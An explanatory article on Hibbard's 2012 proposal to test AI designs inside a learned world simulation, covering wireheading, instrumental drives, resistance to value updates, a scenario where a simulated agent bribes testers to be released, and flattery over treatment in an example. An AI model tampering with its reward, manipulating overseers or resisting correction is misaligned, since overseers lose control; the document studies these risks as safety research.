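# Bill Hibbard's "Decision Support for Safe AI Design" (2012): testing AI designs in a learned simulation

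## The problem Hibbard set out to solve, and the companion paper

*Decision Support for Safe AI Design* is a 2012 conference paper by Bill Hibbard about testing an artificial intelligence (AI) design before anyone builds it. Hibbard proposed a computer system that learns a model of the world, including people, and then runs the proposed AI inside that model. Designers would examine the futures the AI brings about in the simulation and change its goals if they found those futures bad. He called this a decision support system.

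Hibbard wrote the paper for AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability) held at the University of Oxford from 8 to 11 December 2012. His companion paper at the same conference, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, uses the same mathematics and contains the proofs. Springer published both in volume 7716 of its Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence.

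Hibbard came to AI safety from weather visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center, where he was the principal author of Vis5D, a program that let scientists explore weather simulations interactively, in three dimensions and over time. He had been writing about the risks of AI since 2001. Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, quotes him comparing his work on AI risk to the study of climate change. He said that an organisation with large resources, such as Google or IBM, would build advanced AI, and that he belonged to a community that studied the unintended consequences.

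### The framework

Both papers take their mathematics from Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on "universal AI", which describes an idealised agent interacting with an environment. At each discrete time step, the agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation. The interaction history, h, is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given time. An environment model, ρ, gives the probability of each next observation after a history and an action. A utility function, u, scores histories from 0 to 1 and defines all of the agent's goals.

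The agent also needs a temporal discount, a number γ below 1 that multiplies the weight of utility at each further step into the future. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the book in which Hibbard expanded his papers, compares this to how a company values profits, with a dollar next year worth a little less than a dollar now. With γ at 0.9, utility ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as utility now, and with γ at 0.99, about 90 per cent.

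Let ha stand for the history h followed by the action a, and hao for the same history followed by the observation o. The value of a history is its own utility plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

The value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow it, each weighted by its probability under the model:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

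The agent takes the action with the highest value. Suppose one action is certain to lead to a history worth 0.6, while another has equal chances of leading to histories worth 1 and 0. The actions have values of 0.6 and 0.5, so the agent takes the first. Each formula uses the other, and the calculation branches like a chess player's analysis of moves and replies. Hibbard himself describes the agent as playing a giant game of chess against the world.

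John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that any preferences meeting a few consistency conditions amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. Results about the framework therefore apply to agents with almost any coherent set of goals.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, builds its environment model out of computer programs. It considers every program that would have produced the observations so far in response to the agent's actions, and it gives a program n bits long a weight of 2 to the power −n, so shorter programs count more. Hutter proved that no other agent can collect more reward than AIXI in one environment without collecting less in another. But nobody can run AIXI, because a computer has to try programs out to find all those that fit a history, and some of them run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether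 another program will halt, so the search never reaches a point where it can stop. Hibbard avoids this problem by looking for a single program with limited memory, which makes the search finite. Theorists still use AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to a wider class of utility functions.

### Failures known by 2012

AIXI is a reinforcement-learning agent, so it receives a numerical reward with each observation and uses that reward as its utility. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, presented at the 2011 AGI conference, Ring and Orseau examined what happens when such an agent can tamper with its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world that rewrites observations however the agent chooses. A reinforcement-learning agent can set the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every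 step. If the agent expects an average reward of r without the box, using the box becomes the better choice once the agent assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence. For an expected reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and exploring the environment can raise the agent's probability above it.

This is self-delusion, in which the agent alters its own observations or reward signal instead of achieving what its designers intended. Ring and Orseau argued semi-formally, without full proofs, that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would also use the box. They argued that only an agent whose utility came from gaining knowledge would not use it consistently. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard likens the box to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of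 their brains. His remedy, proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), was to define utility on the inferred state of the world and not only on what the agent observes. He supported it with two small worked examples, and how far it holds beyond them is disputed.

An agent can also interfere with the people or things that produce its reward, instead of with its sensors. Daniel Dewey made this argument at the same 2011 conference, in *Learning What to Value*. He wrote that reinforcement learners will often work "at cross-purposes to us" because they maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. Hibbard's book illustrates the danger with an AI that earns reward by helping a man and then operates on his brain so that he rewards it whatever it does. Dewey proposed an agent that starts without knowing its utility function and learns it from evidence that the designers specify.

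An AI can also cause harm without tampering with its rewards. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals from change and acquire resources, unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he gave the example of a chess program. Its goal of playing good chess gives it a reason to stay on, because it can't play once someone turns it off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more generally that some intermediate aims help with nearly any final goal, so even a machine that only calculates the decimals of pi would have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove potential threats, including humans.

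Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom objected that the word suggests an inner urge, whereas people file tax returns without having any drive to do so. Hibbard also dropped Bostrom's term, "instrumental goals", because Hutter's framework contains only a utility function, a model and the actions that follow from them. He wrote instead of "unintended instrumental actions", by which he meant harmful actions, such as seizing resources, that an agent takes because they serve almost any goal. If only the utility function motivates the agent, we can find out whether it will take computers away from people by asking whether doing so raises its utility.

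It is very hard to tell what a powerful agent will do by reading its utility function. The goal "calculate pi", for example, contains no hint of harm. Hibbard contrasts such agents with the self-driving cars of the time, whose engineers designed most of the car's model of the road and could add a rule about waiting for cyclists. An AI that learned its own model of a whole society would meet situations its designers had never thought of, so they would need some way to see what its goals would lead it to do.

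### The companion paper

One response is to give the AI human values, so that robbing people lowers its utility, but someone then has to state those values. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had surveyed the psychology literature and concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values. Hibbard describes an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly gave a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men explained why they had preferred it.

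Hibbard drew an analogy with machine translation, where statistical learning from large samples of real language had outperformed rules written by expert linguists. He suggested that software might learn human values in the same way. But learning them well takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already has the right values. He avoided this circularity by splitting the work between two agents. A model-learning agent only observes the environment and outputs the most probable model of it, which includes every person. An acting agent, written πm, then acts using a utility function derived from the people in that model.

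The designers compile a list of everyone alive when the acting agent starts. For each possible future, the agent asks the modelled version of each person, in ordinary language, to rate it between 0 and 1. Because the model is probabilistic and may give different replies, the agent averages the ratings, weighted by their probability. Nobody has to understand how the model represents a mind, but they do have to trust that it answers as the person would. A modelled person can also rate vast numbers of futures that the real one would never think to mention in a written list of values.

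In the companion paper, modelled people of the present rate future worlds. The obvious alternative is to ask the modelled people in each future how life is going, but Hibbard saw that the agent could then raise its score by changing people until they were easy to please, the failure Dewey had described. Hibbard had made a similar mistake in 2001, when he proposed that AI learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and use it as its reward. He concedes in his book that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. In his later design, the agent runs two copies of the model, one at the present and one at the future in question, and links them so that a modelled person of today can explore the future world through an interactive display before rating it. The agent gains nothing by changing what people will want, because their later wants do not enter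 the score. Hibbard also fixed the list of people at its present membership so that the agent would gain nothing by creating new humans who are easier to satisfy.

The ratings then have to become one number. If n people give a future the ratings s₁ to sₙ, its utility is

[f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₙ)] / n

where f is a function that rises throughout but flattens as it rises (mathematicians call this concave). Hibbard did not pick a particular f. Taking the logarithm to base 2 of 1 + s as an example, lifting one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.24 to the sum, while lifting another's from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.16. The agent therefore gains more by helping those who are worst off. In the book he weighs this against a stricter rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, under which only the lowest rating counts. He rejected that rule because an AI following it would help nobody except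 the least contented person, and would have nothing to work with if that person were inconsolable. The common scale from 0 to 1 does the work of "one person, one vote". It is a convention, since no rigorous method exists for comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

The values of people alive today will go out of date, which is a problem for the design. The companion paper considers whether the acting agent should periodically relearn what people value and who counts as a person, and notes risks on both sides. By the time of the book, Hibbard had decided that it must, asking whether anyone would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries. But an agent that scores futures by today's values can predict that an update will give it different values, so it has a reason to prevent the update. Hibbard recognised this kind of conflict between an agent's utility function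 and the rest of its definition, and in a later chapter of the book he proposed a different architecture to deal with it.

The companion paper offers no proof that the acting agent avoids every unintended behaviour. Hibbard concedes in it that looking at a future is different from living in it, and that human values do not meet the conditions that a utility function requires. He argues instead that the agent would avoid the worst outcomes. Every sane person rates human extinction close to zero, so the agent's utility function does too, and no action that the agent takes to raise its utility will cause extinction. The same goes for anything that a large majority abhors. This is a fair argument about the agent's aims, but it assumes that the modelled people answer as real people would and that the agent correctly predicts the results of its actions. It also offers less assurance to minorities,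 which Hibbard acknowledges in the book, where he recalls that the Nazis came to power in a democracy.

### Reception, and the other use of the model

The companion paper won the Turing Prize for the best AI safety paper at AGI-12. The Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, awarded the prize to mark the centenary of Turing's birth. According to Hobson, the prize was for work that both raises awareness of the problem and makes technical progress on it.

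In an October 2019 article, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard wrote that the companion paper "has since been largely forgotten". He was responding to *Human Compatible*, a new book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which he saw as a form of vindication. Russell wanted machines to have the sole objective of satisfying human preferences, to start out uncertain what those preferences are, and to learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard matched each principle to his own design. He also saw parallels in Russell's discussion of a separate preference model for each person on Earth, and of people watching films of possible future lives and saying which they prefer. He considered it a weakness of his paper that it had not referred to research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour.

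The match is good on the first and third principles but looser on uncertainty. Hibbard's acting agent starts only after the learning stage has chosen the single most probable program. Other programs that fit the evidence almost as well are discarded, so the only remaining uncertainty about what people want is the randomness within the chosen program.

*Decision Support for Safe AI Design* starts from the same learned model as the companion paper, which uses the people simulated in the model to supply an AI's goals. Here, designers can propose a utility function and temporal discount from any source and test them in the model. Living designers examine the simulated futures, while the companion paper relies on modelled people to rate them. Designers could also test the companion paper's method for deriving values as one candidate among others. Without that test, a flaw in the method would come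 to light only once the agent was acting in the world.

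## How the system learns a world and runs an AI inside it

The system first uses π6, the model-learning agent from the companion paper. π6 observes the world for a period that its designers set, then outputs a single computer program, which becomes the simulated world.

### Choosing a model

The candidates are programs that take in actions and produce observations, using limited memory and a source of random numbers. The random numbers mean that each possible observation has a probability. P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce all the observations in the history h, given the actions in h.

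In Hibbard's own example, a program ignores the agent's actions. At every step it produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and the observation 0 with probability 0.2. If an agent acts three times and observes 1, 0 and 1, then

P(h | q) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128

In his book, Hibbard works through a harder case, where the program has two internal states that the agent can't see. Two different sequences of states could have produced the same three observations, one with probability 0.2 and the other with 0.024, so P(h | q) is their sum, 0.224. A model of the real world would need a great many hidden states, because it has to represent things that cameras don't record, such as what people believe.

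A good fit to the history isn't enough. A program that had simply memorised the observations would reproduce them with probability 1 and be useless for predicting anything else. Hibbard therefore gives each program a prior probability of 4^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits, so that shorter programs start out more probable. The learner picks the program that maximises

P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

By Bayes' theorem, this is the most probable program given the history. (The theorem also divides by the overall probability of the history, but that is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking.)

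The 4 in 4^(−|q|) keeps the prior probabilities from adding up to more than 1. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if each had a weight of 2^(−n), the strings of each length would add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. With weights of 4^(−n), the strings of length n add up to 2^(−n), and the total over all lengths is 1. In the book, Hibbard went back to 2^(−|q|) by choosing a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, which rules out enough strings to keep the total within 1.

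Maximising the 2012 score means minimising 2|q| − log₂ P(h | q). The term −log₂ P(h | q) is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the history h with the help of the program q. The learner therefore searches for a short program that compresses the history well. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) describes this principle, minimum description length, as a formal version of Ockham's razor.

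Suppose that 800 of 1,000 observations are 1s. The program in Hibbard's example needs about 722 bits to encode them, while a program that treats 0 and 1 as equally likely needs 1,000. Each bit of encoding adds one point to a program's score, each bit of program length adds two, and the lowest score wins. The better-fitting program therefore wins as long as it is no more than 139 bits longer than the other. A program that stored every observation as a separate bit would score more than 2,000 points for its length alone, and would lose to any short program of either kind.

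Keeping only the winning program can lead to many more wrong predictions than using a Bayesian mixture, which keeps every program that fits and weights each one's predictions by its probability. Hutter compares the two methods in the simple case where programs contain no randomness and the true one is number m in order of simplicity. A learner that follows one program at a time can make up to m − 1 wrong predictions before it reaches the true one, while a mixture makes at most about 2 log₂ m. If m is a million, those limits are 999,999 and about 40. Both methods eventually predict correctly, provided that the true program is on the list. But a mixture over all programs requires an infinite sum, which no computer could finish, although Hibbard notes in the book that one could approximate it as closely as desired.

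### Proposition 1: the search ends

In the companion paper, Hibbard proves that the learner needs to check only a finite number of programs, even though infinitely many exist. He begins with a program that is just a lookup table, listing the observations in the history and producing them in order. If this program is n bits long, its score is 4^(−n), because it reproduces the history with probability 1. Any longer program has a smaller prior and can't fit the history with a probability above 1, so its score is lower. The highest-scoring program therefore has at most n bits, and only finitely many programs are that short.

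Each check must also end, a requirement AIXI does not meet. A program with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible memory contents, so a computer can work out everything the program might do. Hibbard suggests an ordinary programming language with fixed-size arrays and no functions that call themselves. Such a program is equivalent to a table giving the probability of each move from one state to another, but the table can be far larger than the program. The table for a program with 300 bits of memory would cover about 2 × 10^90 states. In the book, Hibbard prefers programs because one function can serve many similar situations.

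The search is finite but too large for anyone to carry out. If the lookup table has 1,000 bits, there are about 2 × 10^301 programs to check, and each further bit doubles the number. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about enough for one long sentence, whereas the history covers the observed lives of everyone in the world. Hibbard says in the book that the procedure is "not practical for learning environment models" and that agents in a finite universe will have to approximate it.

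Hibbard valued Proposition 1 as theory. It defines the learner exactly, in a form that a computer could in principle carry out, so he could try to prove something about how the learner behaves. In a 2015 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he said that most researchers in his field assumed programs with unlimited memory, and that he hoped someone would take his work on programs with finite memory further.

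### Surrogate agents

The proposed AI will act inside the model, so the model has to predict the likely results of an AI's actions. The model-learning agent therefore needs a history that contains such actions. But Hibbard doesn't want a powerful learner acting in the world before anyone knows what it would do.

Hibbard's solution is to have other AIs act in the learner's place. Many surrogate agents, each about as intelligent as a human, talk and communicate visually with people while the learner only observes. The surrogates are independent of the learner and of each other. Hibbard assumes they are safe, which is a large assumption because the design is meant to test whether AI is safe. His reason, given in the book, is that each surrogate communicates with only one person and never with another surrogate. None can therefore build a model of a whole society, which he regards as the source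 of the danger.

The learner also observes how people interact with each other and with physical objects. Hibbard concedes in the book that an AI design relying on this much knowledge of every person is "extremely intrusive". He suggests that people could decline to talk to a surrogate, or go further and ask to be observed only incidentally, for example when someone else is speaking to them. Either choice would give the model less information about that person.

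### Proposition 2: the learner has no reason to interfere

Proposition 2 is that the model-learning agent will report its model accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions. The learner has no utility function in the usual sense, but Hibbard treats the score P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|) as an implicit one and reporting the model as an implicit action. The score depends only on the program q and the history h, and the history is already over when the learner computes the score, so the learner can't improve it with a false report. The history may contain evidence of how people plan to use the model, but the learner makes no predictions, so it doesn't predict the effects of its report.

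Hibbard's learner is scored only on the past, so it cannot improve its score by influencing what happens after its report. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a different case, an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Such an AI might do well by making the world more predictable. For instance, a traffic forecast that frightens people into staying at home could make the following week's traffic much easier to predict.

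The proof of Proposition 2 covers the learner as Hibbard defines it, which finds the best program by exact calculation and so gains nothing from more computing power. A real learner could examine only a tiny fraction of the programs, and would probably find a better one with more computing power. If its builders used a trained AI system to guide the search, that system might act to get more computing power, and Proposition 2 would not rule this out.

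In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a trained system of this general kind, which learns from a fixed set of data to estimate how probable statements are. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers, much as Hibbard's learner never scores the effects of its report. But training only approximates the ideal, and it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that this is unlikely if certain assumptions hold about the training and about how rare dangerous predictors are. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training doesn't directly push it to do so. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. It gives weaker assurance than Hibbard's proof, but it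 applies to a system that people might be able to build.

### Running the proposed agent

For the test, the decision support system defines a simulated counterpart for every real action and observation. It translates the history into these counterparts and applies the same selection rule to get the simulated world, which starts from the present.

The proposed agent, π′, then takes the action with the highest value under its own utility function and temporal discount. The system samples the next observation from the model's probabilities, given the history and that action. It adds the action and observation to the history, and the agent chooses again, until the simulation cutoff. From then on the agent's utility is zero, a rule Hibbard included as a safeguard.

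The agent also uses the learned model for its own predictions, so the probabilities it assigns are always correct inside the simulation. This helps explain why Hibbard says the simulations don't have to predict the future accurately. A run shows a future that the agent would steer towards if the world worked as the model does. Designers can object to that future even if the real one would turn out differently.

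Because the simulated actions match the real ones one for one, the agent under test can take the same actions as the surrogates. To test an AI that runs power stations, designers would need a history in which surrogates had run power stations. Exact planning, like exact learning, is infeasible. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step, an agent looking 20 steps ahead would have to consider 10^40 histories.

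The 2012 paper defines the test only for agents that maximise a utility function. In his 2014 book, Hibbard extended it to any policy, meaning any rule that assigns an action to each history. This includes agents that act on logical proofs, and would also include systems that learn which actions work well without building an explicit model of the world. In the interview, Hibbard gave DeepMind's Atari-playing program as an example of such a system. Designers could still watch what this kind of policy does in the simulation, even if nobody had written down its goals.

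### Exploring the results

Chance affects every run, so the same agent can bring about different futures from the same starting point. The system therefore runs each proposed agent many times to produce an ensemble, as weather forecasters do with their models. A larger ensemble is more likely to reveal rare disasters. An outcome with a probability of 1 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 runs, and about a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 300.

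As another safeguard, designers see nothing until all the runs have ended. They then explore the recorded futures in a display that combines Google Earth with Vis5D, Hibbard's weather program. They can move around the map, zoom in, and play events forward from the present to the cutoff. The display places simulated sights and sounds where the agent's cameras and microphones would have picked them up, as Google Earth does with street views. Designers can also search for a person or object using text, pictures or recordings. The system marks each match with an icon whose colour and shape represent properties of the match.

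The Space Science and Engineering Center's *Vis5D* page includes a picture of four members of a European ensemble forecast in a grid. Hibbard wanted the same layout for simulated futures, with every panel showing the same place at the same moment. The system would also calculate statistics for each run, such as people's health, wealth and intelligence.

In an invented example, a company wants to test an AI that looks after patients. For each patient, the AI can either treat the illness or flatter the patient. Treatment gives a 0.9 chance of good health but, because it is unpleasant, an average reported satisfaction of 0.6. Flattery gives a 0.3 chance of good health and a reported satisfaction of 0.95.

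| Action | Chance of good health | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Flatter | 0.3 | 0.95 |

The designer first sets the utility function to the patients' reported satisfaction. The agent expects a score of 0.95 from flattery and 0.6 from treatment, so it flatters everyone. Reported satisfaction in the runs is excellent, but the health statistics show that only about 30 per cent of patients are healthy. The designer then changes the utility function to score health, inferred from the model's state rather than from patients' reports. The agent now expects 0.9 from treatment and 0.3 from flattery, so it treats everyone, and about 90 per cent of patients are healthy in the next set of runs.

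The designer might prefer a mixture of the two measures. Treatment then scores higher only if health has more than about 37 per cent of the weight, and runs at different weights would show where the agent's behaviour switches. The designer could work out a case this simple on paper, but the simulation is for cases where nobody knows the figures in advance or where nobody has thought that the AI might use flattery. The designer still has to look at the health statistics.

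The same method can expose a badly chosen temporal discount. Suppose each step is a week, and treatment lowers the health score to 0.1 for ten weeks before raising it to 0.9 permanently. Flattery still gives 0.3 throughout. An agent that scores health with γ at 0.85 gives the later benefit too little weight and chooses flattery, while the same agent with γ at 0.99 chooses treatment.

### Distortion near the cutoff

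Because utility is zero after the cutoff, the agent behaves differently shortly before it. In the example with ten weeks of side effects, an agent with γ at 0.99 treats patients for most of the simulation. But if someone falls ill with 13 weeks or fewer to go, too little time remains for the benefits of treatment to make up for the side effects, so the agent flatters that patient instead. A designer who looked only at the last few weeks would conclude that the AI neglects the sick, even though it would keep treating them without a cutoff.

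Hibbard recognised this problem and recommended setting the cutoff later than the period that designers care about. How much later depends on the discount. If utility is the same at every step, the share of an agent's total value that lies k or more steps ahead is γ^k. This share falls to 1 per cent after about 459 steps when γ is 0.99, and after about 4,603 steps when γ is 0.999. These margins are cautious, since the agent in the example changes its behaviour only in the last 13 weeks, but even 1 per cent of the value could change a very close decision.

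The margin can add decades to the simulation. In the companion paper, Hibbard recommends a γ close to 1 so that the long-term consequences of an AI's actions count. If each step is a week and γ is 0.999, the margin is 4,603 steps, or about 88 years, so designers who wanted to examine the next 20 years would have to simulate about 108. In the book, Hibbard's test equations omit the rule that sets utility to zero, which removes both this source of distortion and the safeguard.

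## Would the test be safe to run?

The decision support system has to run an AI whose goals may be harmful and whose abilities may exceed those of its testers. The proposed agent controls no machines, and its actions and their results are only simulated. But it has a detailed model of human beings, and it might be able to use that model to influence the people who eventually look at what it did.

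The simulation's model is learned from observing the real world, so it may include the fact that people have built a decision support system. Hibbard accepted that the agent might therefore work out that it is in a simulation. His safeguards are meant to leave the agent with no use for this knowledge.

### The bribery scenario

Suppose designers test an agent whose goal is to raise a company's real profits. Simulated sales don't raise real profits. The agent can affect real profits only through the testers, so it has a reason to put things into the simulation that will influence what they do. Hibbard proposes defining the agent's utility function only on the simulated world, so that real profits don't affect its utility.

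The agent could still try to bribe the testers. They control the computer that runs the simulation, so they could change the simulated world to raise the agent's utility. In return, the agent could offer to work for them in the real world, which would require them to let it act outside the simulation. It would make the offer in speech or writing inside the simulation, where the testers would come across it.

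Hibbard added two more safeguards to remove the agent's incentive to make such an offer. The testers see nothing until the run is over, and everything after the cutoff has a utility of zero. Suppose a run covers 20 simulated years and the agent makes an offer in year five. The testers can't reward it during those 20 years, and if they extend the simulation to reward it later, the reward has no utility. The agent could get round this by rewriting its own utility function to count later events. To rule this out, Hibbard relies on a proof in his paper on model-based utility functions that, under certain assumptions, agents do not choose to modify themselves.

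| Step in the scenario | What removes the reason for it |
|---|---|
| The agent influences testers to change the real world | Its utility depends only on the simulated world |
| Testers reward the agent before the cutoff | Nobody looks until the runs have ended |
| Testers reward the agent after the cutoff | Utility after the cutoff is zero |
| The agent changes its utility function so that later events count | Hibbard's proof about self-modification |

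These safeguards are meant to make an offer pointless, though one would still be possible. Hibbard warns against imagining the agent as a prisoner. A person confined to a simulation would want to get out, because human motives concern the real world. In his book, Hibbard reverses the comparison and says that people who knew of a simulated copy of their world would have no urge to escape into it.

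The system runs each agent many times, and testers who watched several runs at once could carry messages or favours from one to another. Waiting to look at the results until all the runs have ended prevents this. Designers may still use what they learn from one set of runs to set up the next, but Hibbard found it hard to see why an agent in one simulation would try to affect a later one. He called these issues "subtle" and did not claim that they were "completely resolved".

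The test could still be unsafe because the agent acts on what its model predicts, and the model may predict that testers will break the rules. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent chance that they will look early and accept an offer from the agent. Making an offer then has some expected value, so the agent may make one if it gives up little by doing so. The simulation draws its events from the same model, so about one offer in ten would appear to succeed even if the real testers had kept every rule. When the testers later opened the recordings, they would find offers addressed to them. These would be a useful warning about the design, but the testers could also act on them.

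Without the zero-utility rule, the book's version of the test relies even more on the agent's predictions. Hibbard argues that an agent that learns it is in a test will also learn when the simulation ends, and that people will look only when it is "too late to help". But an agent might learn that it is in a test without learning when the simulation ends, or it might expect testers to extend the simulation. The 2012 rule made an extension worthless to the agent, whatever it expected. Hibbard may have left the rule out because the book's test also covers agents with no utility function, and the rule would be meaningless for them.

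### What observation lets out

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a similar arrangement, a "leakproof" virtual world in which people could study an advanced AI before deciding whether to release it. He concluded that no such world could be both leakproof and useful. A survey of proposals for controlling advanced AI, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), quotes his reason: "the moment we observe a virtual environment, some information leaks out". Preventing every leak would mean that the AI had no effect on anyone, which would make it useless.

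Hibbard acknowledged Chalmers's conclusion that information would flow in both directions. In his own system, a great deal of information has to flow in, because the simulation is built from observations of people's lives. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AI with knowledge of human psychology could manipulate the people around it, and that one unaware of humans would be less likely to try but could do far fewer jobs. Hibbard can't keep the AI unaware of humans, because his test is meant to find out how it would treat them.

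Chalmers later distinguished between observed and unobserved simulations, which partly helps Hibbard's case. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suggested that if we live in a simulation, its creators will probably destroy us before we can threaten them. In *The Singularity*, a reply to Prinz and other commentators, Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved, with their creators gathering statistics at the end. He thought that creators might well find ways to keep such simulations from posing much danger to them, and that the greatest danger of leakage came from observed simulations.

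Hibbard's test falls between these two cases. Nobody watches the simulation while it runs, but testers later move around inside a recording of it, looking and listening. The delay prevents the agent from trying one message, seeing how a tester responds and then trying a better one. But the testers still receive everything the agent put into the recording, and a message can influence people who can't reply to it.

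A more cautious version would show testers only statistics. If the system reported health, wealth and intelligence as whole percentages for each of 100 runs, those 300 numbers would contain at most about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, roughly two sentences of text. An hour of recorded video can take up a billion bytes. The agent could still influence the statistics, but it would have far less room for a persuasive message. However, the testers would lose the display, where they might notice a harm that nobody had thought to measure.

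Hibbard compared his system with an "oracle", an AI that takes no actions except answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and found that even this narrow kind of AI presents considerable challenges. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain some of these in their survey. For example, it is hard to define "take no actions" correctly, and an oracle that took no other actions could still give bad advice.

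Hibbard's agent has less contact with people than an oracle does. An oracle receives new questions after each answer, so it can learn how its users react, whereas the agent under test never hears from its testers. But an oracle's answers can be very short. Yampolskiy had also proposed asking only "safe questions", which people could in principle have answered without the AI's help, such as which of two possible cancer treatments to investigate first. The answer would only save the researchers time. A simulated future lacks this protection, because its value lies in showing people things that they could not have worked out.

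Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered nesting virtual worlds, so that an AI that broke out of one would find itself in the next. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the three concluded that the idea was not very promising. Extra layers would also do little to solve Chalmers's problem, since the testers have to see into the innermost world.

Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Hibbard's paper in one sentence of a passage on virtual worlds, writing that he "attempts to show that the AGI can be built to be safe". This doesn't distinguish between the paper's two agents. The safety proof covers the model-learning agent. For the proposed agent, which is more dangerous, Hibbard offers only the arguments about motive described above.

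They report that writers on confinement broadly agree that external restrictions might buy time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a true superintelligence. They still consider confinement worthwhile as a first line of defence, because a project might unexpectedly develop a powerful AI without having spent much on security, and cheap, easily installed software could contain it if its intelligence was still limited. But they also fear that such software would create "a false sense of security", with teams believing they had done their duty because they were running a basic confinement procedure.

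The argument for cheap software doesn't help Hibbard's proposal much, because a system that first has to learn a model of the world would be neither cheap nor easy to install. The warning does apply, because a team that had gone to the trouble of building such a system would be tempted to treat any AI inside it as contained. Hibbard relied less on confining the agent than on its motives. If the agent has no reason to influence the real world, the number of ways it could do so matters less.

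### Whether the goal stays inside the simulation

If an agent follows Hibbard's equations exactly, its goal concerns only the simulation, because its utility function computes a score solely from the history of one run. But the simulation is also a set of values in the memory of a real computer. An agent whose goal is to make simulated patients healthy can treat them, or it can get someone to edit the memory. If the utility function measures only whether the patients are healthy, both methods get the same score. This is how the bribery scenario arises, even though the agent has no goals for the outside world.

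Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found a related weakness in Hibbard's remedy for self-delusion, which is to define the agent's utility function on the state of the world. In the main text they say Hibbard "argues convincingly" that such an agent would not delude itself, but in an appendix they show that this depends on which parts of the state the utility function uses.

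They divide the state s into two parts. One part, d, describes what the agent has done to its own reward signal, and the other, which can be written w, is everything else. If utility depends only on w, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(w | a) u(w)

where the sum covers every possible w. Tampering with the signal changes d, which does not appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by it. But a designer could instead choose the utility function

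u(s) = d(r)

where r is the reward that the agent has really earned and d(r) is the reward that its altered sensor reports. This is also a function of the state, because the state includes the sensor. The agent can make d report a reward of 1 whatever happens, and its utility is then always 1. Everitt and Hutter conclude that basing utility on states is no guarantee against self-delusion.

According to a footnote in their paper, Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his model-based utility functions were different in spirit from functions that depend only on w. They answered that a similar argument against self-delusion seemed to apply to both. The disagreement is narrow, since both sides think that a well-chosen function removes the incentive for self-delusion. But a designer could still choose badly. Scoring a simulated hospital by the readings on its monitors, for example, would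 be the mistake that Everitt and Hutter describe.

An agent that learns its goal as it goes along presents a harder case. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess-playing agent that is unsure whether its designers want it to win. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. Losing on purpose has an expected value of

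2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But suppose that it can lose and also set its reward sensor to report 1. Only the second utility function gives a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent takes the report as proof that the second function is correct. It now values the loss at 1, and it prefers to lose.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow only actions that keep the agent's prediction of the reported reward in agreement with its beliefs about what its designers want. Fixing the sensor at 1 breaks this rule, because the agent is certain that the sensor will report 1 but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves a reward of 1. They tried the rule in a toy model with 20 states. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose to delude itself and collected the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could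 choose only states where the reported reward was accurate. The proof covers an agent that takes a single action, and they call their results a tentative starting point.

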